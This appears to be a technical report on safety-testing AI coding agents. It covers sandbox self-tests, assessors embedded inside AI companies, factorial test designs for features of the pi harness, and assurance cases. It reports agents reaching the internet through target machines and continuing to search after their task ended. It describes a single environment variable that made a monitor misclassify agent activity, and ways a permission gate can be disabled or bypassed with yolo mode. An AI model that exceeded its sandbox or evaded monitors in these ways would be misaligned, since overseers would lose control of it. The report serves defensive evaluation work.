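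A self-test of a network limit attempts a connection that should fail, and a self-test of a file limit attempts to write to a forbidden folder. Each test also needs to attempt a permitted action that should succeed, because a broken test script could otherwise look like a working limit.

Testing the environment directly is far more efficient than waiting for an agent to reveal the problem, because a single connection attempt can expose an open network. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, even a perfect review of 1,000 transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of finding an incident.

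However, the test has to cover every route to the internet. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent's own container was connected. In two others, the agent got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a test run only from its starting point could have missed that route.

The results of a start-up test can also become outdated during the run. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model began searching elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 also lost contact with its target and tried to abandon the task, but the exit command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. Opus tried to exit seven more times. In reruns where Anthropic gave the internal model a working exit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Testers should therefore check the exit command as well as the network, and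 repeat both checks during long runs.

Signed records can use hashes to prove which prompt and policy an evaluator loaded, but not that the environment matched them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. In these incidents, a hash would have confirmed that the models received the intended prompt, including its false statement about the internet.

### Assessors inside the company

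Outside evaluators usually test a model through a remote connection, so they cannot check the monitors and permissions that a developer uses internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent assessors access similar to an employee's. The assessors would examine whether monitors cover agents' important actions, whether agents can bypass their restrictions, and whether the models behave as intended. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

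They base the case partly on a March 2026 trial in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting passed to a program when it starts, made Anthropic's software misclassify the activity of internal agents, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. A list of settings could still have shown the monitor as switched on, and METR said the flaw would be hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

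In a second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had less access. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent assessors employee-like access, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. The continuous, broad system the paper recommends was still a proposal at that point. It also focuses on agents that developers use internally, so an assessor could confirm that Anthropic monitors its own agents and still not know which permission mode a customer has chosen.

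## A sixteen-configuration test plan for five agent features

Baltes and Treude end their survey by proposing an experiment. They plan to add five features to pi, an open-source coding harness with few built-in features, and test 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The experiment, which was still only a plan in October 2026, would mainly measure task success and cost. With some changes, the same design could be used to test safety.

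Users of pi add features as separate programs called extensions. Each has its own version number, so researchers can add one feature while the rest of the harness stays the same. Baltes and Treude don't name the extensions they will use, but *Extension Examples*, a page of pi's documentation, describes one of each kind:

| Letter | Feature | What pi's example does |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | Permission gate | Asks the user before dangerous shell commands, such as recursive deletion |
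| *S* | Subagents | Hands tasks to specialised agents, each with its own context |
| *P* | Plan mode | Lets the agent explore without making changes and tracks the steps of its plan |
| *T* | To-do list | Gives the agent a tool for keeping a task list |
| *C* | Compaction | Summarises the whole conversation, in place of pi's built-in method |

When *C* is off, pi still compacts long sessions in its usual way, so all 32 combinations include compaction. Baltes and Treude will run each chosen combination on the same coding tasks with one open-weight and one commercial model, and use programs to check the results.

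A safety test would need tasks in which the agent can do damage, a check for that damage, and sessions long enough to trigger compaction. Its designers would also have to decide who or what answers the gate's approval prompts. *Permission Gate Hook*, a version of the gate from an offshoot of pi, blocks dangerous commands when no user is present, so an unattended test with it would measure a stricter agent than the one people use. A script that approves everything would make the gate useless. One compromise is a script that approves dangerous commands about as often as people do. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved them 86% of the time.

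### Building the sixteen configurations

Write +1 for an option that is on and −1 for one that is off. List all 16 combinations of *G*, *S*, *P* and *T*, then set *C* in each row to the product of the other four. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, describe this construction. Here are seven of the rows:

| Row | *G* | *S* | *P* | *T* | *C* | Features on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
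| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Compaction |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Gate |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Subagents |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Gate, subagents, compaction |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Subagents, plan mode, compaction |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Gate, subagents, plan mode |
| 16 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | All five |

Every row has an odd number of features on, so plain pi, with no extensions, is not on the list. Five rows have one feature on, ten have three, and one has all five. Setting *C* to minus the product gives the other 16 combinations, which include plain pi but not the version with all five features. Baltes and Treude do not specify which half they will run. A safety tester using either half should add any popular configuration missing from it.

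Each combination of settings for any four options appears exactly once. We built the list that way for *G*, *S*, *P* and *T*. Any other four, such as *G*, *S*, *P* and *C*, determine the remaining option. Here *T* = *G* × *S* × *P* × *C*, because multiplying a setting by itself gives 1. No two different rows can therefore have the same settings for those four options, so the 16 rows must include all 16 combinations. Each combination of settings for three options then appears in two rows, and each combination for two options appears in four. In t-wise sampling, this is called 4-wise coverage, and no smaller sample can achieve it.

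The list is also balanced. To estimate the gate's average effect, a tester compares the eight rows that have it with the eight that don't. Each of the other options is on in half the rows of each group, so their separate effects cancel. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a smaller design of this kind, with eight of the 16 combinations of four coding-agent components.

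### Finding a hazard and identifying its cause

Imagine an agent in plan mode writes in its plan that a certain folder must be left alone. The new compaction drops that line, and a subagent, which sees only the instructions it receives, empties the folder. Suppose this happens in 8% of sessions with *S*, *P* and *C* all on, and never otherwise. All three are on in rows 7 and 16, so a tester who runs every row a hundred times is almost certain to see the harm.

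Working out the cause is harder. These are the average risks for each setting of the gate and the to-do list, which have nothing to do with the harm:

| | To-do list off | To-do list on |
|---|---|---|
| Gate off | 2% | 0% |
| Gate on | 0% | 2% |

The earlier formula gives an interaction of 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4 points between the gate and the to-do list. Across all 32 combinations, each of the four averages would be 1% and the interaction would be zero. The false interaction appears because *S* × *P* × *C* equals *G* × *T* in every one of the 16 rows. The tester is measuring the sum of the *S* × *P* × *C* and *G* × *T* effects, which statisticians call aliases.

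In this design, the effect of each option is aliased with the interaction of the other four, and the interaction of each pair is aliased with the interaction of the other three. Box and Hunter call this resolution V. The design separates the effects of single options and pairs from one another, but to credit a result to a pair, an analyst has to assume that the interaction of the other three options is negligible.

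Baltes and Treude make that assumption, citing a study of configurable software in which interactions between two features were the most common. Box and Hunter reason that outcomes usually vary smoothly, or behave similarly across the versions compared. They also warn that assuming in advance that an effect is negligible is usually too strong, and recommend treating it as a tentative assumption to check as results come in.

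The assumption may work well enough for measures such as cost. But if a hazard needs three options at once, its three-way interaction is not small. With each letter standing for +1 or −1, the risk in the example is

$$R = 8\% \times \frac{1+S}{2} \times \frac{1+P}{2} \times \frac{1+C}{2} = 1\% \times (1 + S + P + C + SP + SC + PC + SPC)$$

The three-way term is as large as any of the others. If the tester treats it as zero, the analysis puts *GT* in its place, and the prediction for every untested combination is off by two points:

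| Untested combination | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pi | 2% | 0% |
| Gate and subagents | −2% | 0% |
| Gate, subagents, plan mode and compaction | 6% | 8% |

The second row shows a negative risk, which is impossible, so the tester might notice that something is wrong. The quality of the fit would not reveal the problem, because a model with 16 terms always fits 16 averages perfectly.

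Repeating the same rows doesn't solve this problem either. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) ran the 16-of-32 design twice on five changes to the training of a small language model and measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. The most helpful change lowered average loss by 0.098, and none of the ten pairwise figures exceeded 0.013 in size, which fits the idea that interactions are often small. The pairwise figures from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.94, so they were mostly not noise. But each figure is still the sum of a two-way and a three-way effect, and more rounds would make the estimate of that sum more precise without separating the two effects.

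Sengupta's results also show why it matters which combinations a test leaves out. An extra gating layer inside the model lowered loss by 0.019 when added alone to the standard model, but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. Using all five changes together gave the best result. The combination of the other four without the gating layer was in the untested half, so we can't tell whether removing that layer would have improved the result further.

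In the pi example, one extra configuration can distinguish between two explanations that fit the 16 rows equally well. The harm may need *S*, *P* and *C*, or it may need subagents, plan mode and matching settings of the gate and to-do list. If the gate is added to *S*, *P* and *C*, the harm will still occur under the first explanation but not under the second. With a true rate of 8%, 36 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. The transcripts of the failed sessions would also help, since they might show the subagent emptying the folder and the summary that omitted the warning.

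### How many sessions a rare failure takes

The calculation behind the upper limits for auto mode also gives the number of sessions needed to find a rare failure. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure of probability *p* at least once in *n* independent sessions,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate | Sessions in one configuration | Sessions in all 16 |
|---|---|---|
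| 5% | 59 | 944 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,784 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 9,568 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,920 |

Recent releases of Qwen Code used about 668,000 tokens per task in the study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues. At that rate, 9,568 sessions would use 6.4 billion tokens, and testing two models, as Baltes and Treude plan to, would use 12.8 billion. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the two-model test would cost $12,800. If each session lasted 15 minutes, it would take 4,784 hours, or two days with 100 sessions in parallel. A company could afford this before a major release, but probably not for several releases a week. Searching for failures that occur in 0.1% of sessions would cost five times as much.

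The sessions should also cover many different tasks, because 598 attempts at one task reveal little about the others.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a test of Codex and Claude Code with 144 combinations, each run once. Running each combination once can work for estimating average effects, because every run contributes to several averages, but it is a poor way to look for rare harm. Even if each of the 144 runs had a 0.5% chance of failure, the test would show no failures about half the time.

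The figure of 598 sessions per configuration is for a failure that occurs in only one of the 16. A hazard that needs fewer settings occurs in several rows, and sessions in all of them count towards finding it. For a failure rate of 0.5% wherever the hazard is present:

| Settings the hazard needs | Rows that contain it | Sessions per row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 75 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2,400 |
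| 3 | 2 | 299 | 4,784 |
| 4 | 1 | 598 | 9,568 |

Running all 32 combinations takes no more sessions than running half of them, and it leaves no aliases. A hazard that needs four settings occurs in two of the 32, so 299 sessions in each give the same 95% chance of finding it, and 32 × 299 is again 9,568. If a hazard needs all five settings, the half design has a 95% chance of finding it when its combination is among the 16 tested and no chance otherwise. The full design has a 78% chance in either case.

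For a safety test of five features with hundreds of sessions per configuration, running all 32 combinations is therefore better. The half design saves money when each configuration is expensive to set up or check, as with JHipster, or when the tester can afford only one or two runs of each, as in Sengupta's experiment. Loading a different set of pi extensions, by contrast, takes little effort. With ten or twenty options, however, running every combination would be impractical, and the tester would have to run only a fraction of them.

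### Spending a fixed budget

If a tester can run 9,600 sessions with one model, dividing them equally gives each of the 32 combinations 300 sessions, enough to detect a 1% failure rate in any one of them. The main argument for an equal division is that it doesn't depend on anyone guessing which combinations are dangerous. JHipster's developers used expert knowledge and usage data to choose 12 configurations, and all 12 passed, while more than a third of the full set failed.

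But most of the 32 configurations may have few users. If the goal is to estimate or reduce the harm users experience, it makes sense to divide the sessions by use. A configuration with half of all use would get 4,800 sessions, enough to find a failure rate of about 0.06%, and a failure there would affect the most people. A configuration with 1% of use would get 96 sessions, which leaves a 62% chance of missing a 0.5% failure rate. This method also needs usage data, which the developers of an open-source harness may not have, and the data become outdated when a default changes.

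Failures also differ in how much damage they do. Suppose sessions with subagents and no gate make up 5% of use, and a failure in one does 100 times as much damage as a failure elsewhere because it tends to destroy a database instead of a file. If failure rates are equal, these sessions account for 84% of the expected damage, which is a good reason to give them most of the budget. But someone has to predict which combinations are severe, and in the simulated control room, few people would have predicted that adding a safety advisor could coincide with more successful attacks.

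A tester can also reserve part of the budget for extra sessions where early results are surprising or disagree. Box and Hunter recommend running experiments in groups, so that later groups can resolve ambiguities left by earlier ones. In the folder example, this took only 36 extra sessions. However, the tester may mistake chance variation for a real difference. If all 32 combinations had the same true failure rate of 0.5%, then after 300 sessions each, about seven would show no failures and about two would show four or more. A tester who investigates those two should estimate their failure rates from new sessions only, because they were chosen for their high initial results.

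A tester can divide the available sessions among these approaches. For example, running 100 sessions on every combination would use 3,200 sessions and find any hazard that needs up to four settings and occurs at least 1.5% of the time. Another 4,800 could go to combinations that are common or could do severe damage, and 1,600 to following up unexpected results. The right proportions depend on how much the tester trusts the usage data and the predictions of severity. A tester with little confidence in either should use more sessions to test every combination.

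### Removing configurations instead of testing them

A developer can also reduce the number of configurations that need testing. If pi always ran with the gate on, only the 16 combinations of the other four features would remain. The half design also has 16 configurations, but these would be the complete set, so there would be no aliases. A weaker rule, allowing subagents only when the gate is on, would remove eight of the 32 configurations and leave 24.

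Such a rule helps only if the software enforces it. *pi-permission-system* (masurii, 2026) describes a permission gate extension for pi that enforces some limits well. If a user's global settings deny an action, a project's settings cannot allow it. If an error in the rules file prevents the extension from reading its rules, it asks the user about every action.

Other parts of the same gate are easy to switch off. One setting disables the whole extension, and pi then starts without it. Another, yolo mode, automatically approves every action that would otherwise require confirmation, but it does not override denials. Users and other extensions can turn on yolo mode during a session, and by default it stays on in later sessions. "Gate on" therefore covers at least two configurations, which a tester could not tell apart from a list of installed extensions alone.

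To make the gate compulsory, pi or the program that launches it would have to check that the gate is active and refuse to start if it isn't. The gate can't do this check itself, because a disabled extension doesn't run. The same program would also have to block yolo mode or end the session when someone turns it on.

Compulsory settings have drawbacks. Someone who runs pi in a disposable container with no valuable data gains little from a gate that interrupts the work. If a required monitor depends on an outside service, an outage stops the agent. And because pi is open source, anyone can delete the check and run the excluded combinations. An employer can prevent this on computers it controls, but a developer who publishes a safety result can only state that the result applies to unmodified copies. Locking a setting is most attractive when the excluded configurations are dangerous and few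 people need them.

### One safety argument for every valid configuration

With fewer valid configurations, it also becomes easier to argue for the safety of all of them at once. Murphy and colleagues developed a formal method for this, using an assurance case, and demonstrated it on a family of medical devices. Its central idea is configuration invariance. A property *Q* is invariant under a condition φ if

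$$Q(c)\ \text{holds for every valid configuration } c \text{ that satisfies } \varphi$$

For pi, *Q* could be "no shell command that matches the gate's list of dangerous patterns runs without approval", and φ could be "the gate is on and yolo mode is off". The argument breaks *Q* into smaller claims, each labelled with the configurations it applies to. The claim that the gate receives every shell command from the main agent applies whenever φ holds, while the claim that it also receives commands from subagents applies only when subagents are on. In masurii's gate, a subagent with no screen can forward its approval request to the main session, so the evidence for the subagent claim would have to cover the forwarding code.

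The to-do list and compaction don't appear in the argument unless their code can affect the gate, so one argument can cover all 16 combinations that include the gate. Testing all 16 would not establish the same thing, because a test can miss a rare sequence of events that lets a command through. But the argument still depends on sound evidence, and *Q* does not cover dangerous commands that match none of the patterns.

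After a software change, the method sorts configurations into three groups: "reuse", where the old evidence still supports the claim; "recheck", where the analysis does not show whether it does; and "revise", where the argument is missing something it now requires. For example, if the gate is compulsory and a developer updates the subagent extension, the eight combinations without subagents can keep their result, provided the update does not affect them, and the eight with subagents may need rechecking. If the developer later makes the gate optional, 16 more combinations become valid. Murphy and colleagues put all newly permitted configurations in "revise", so the earlier assurance does not cover any of them, however similar they are to configurations it already covered.

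This approach suits claims about code that are either true or false. It is much harder to apply to claims such as "the agent deletes a needed file in fewer than 0.5% of sessions". That rate depends on the model and on all the text it reads, including the to-do list and any summary, so replacing the model could change it in every configuration. A developer can use an invariance argument to show that dangerous commands reach the gate, but needs repeated sessions to measure how often the agent issues them and how often someone approves them.
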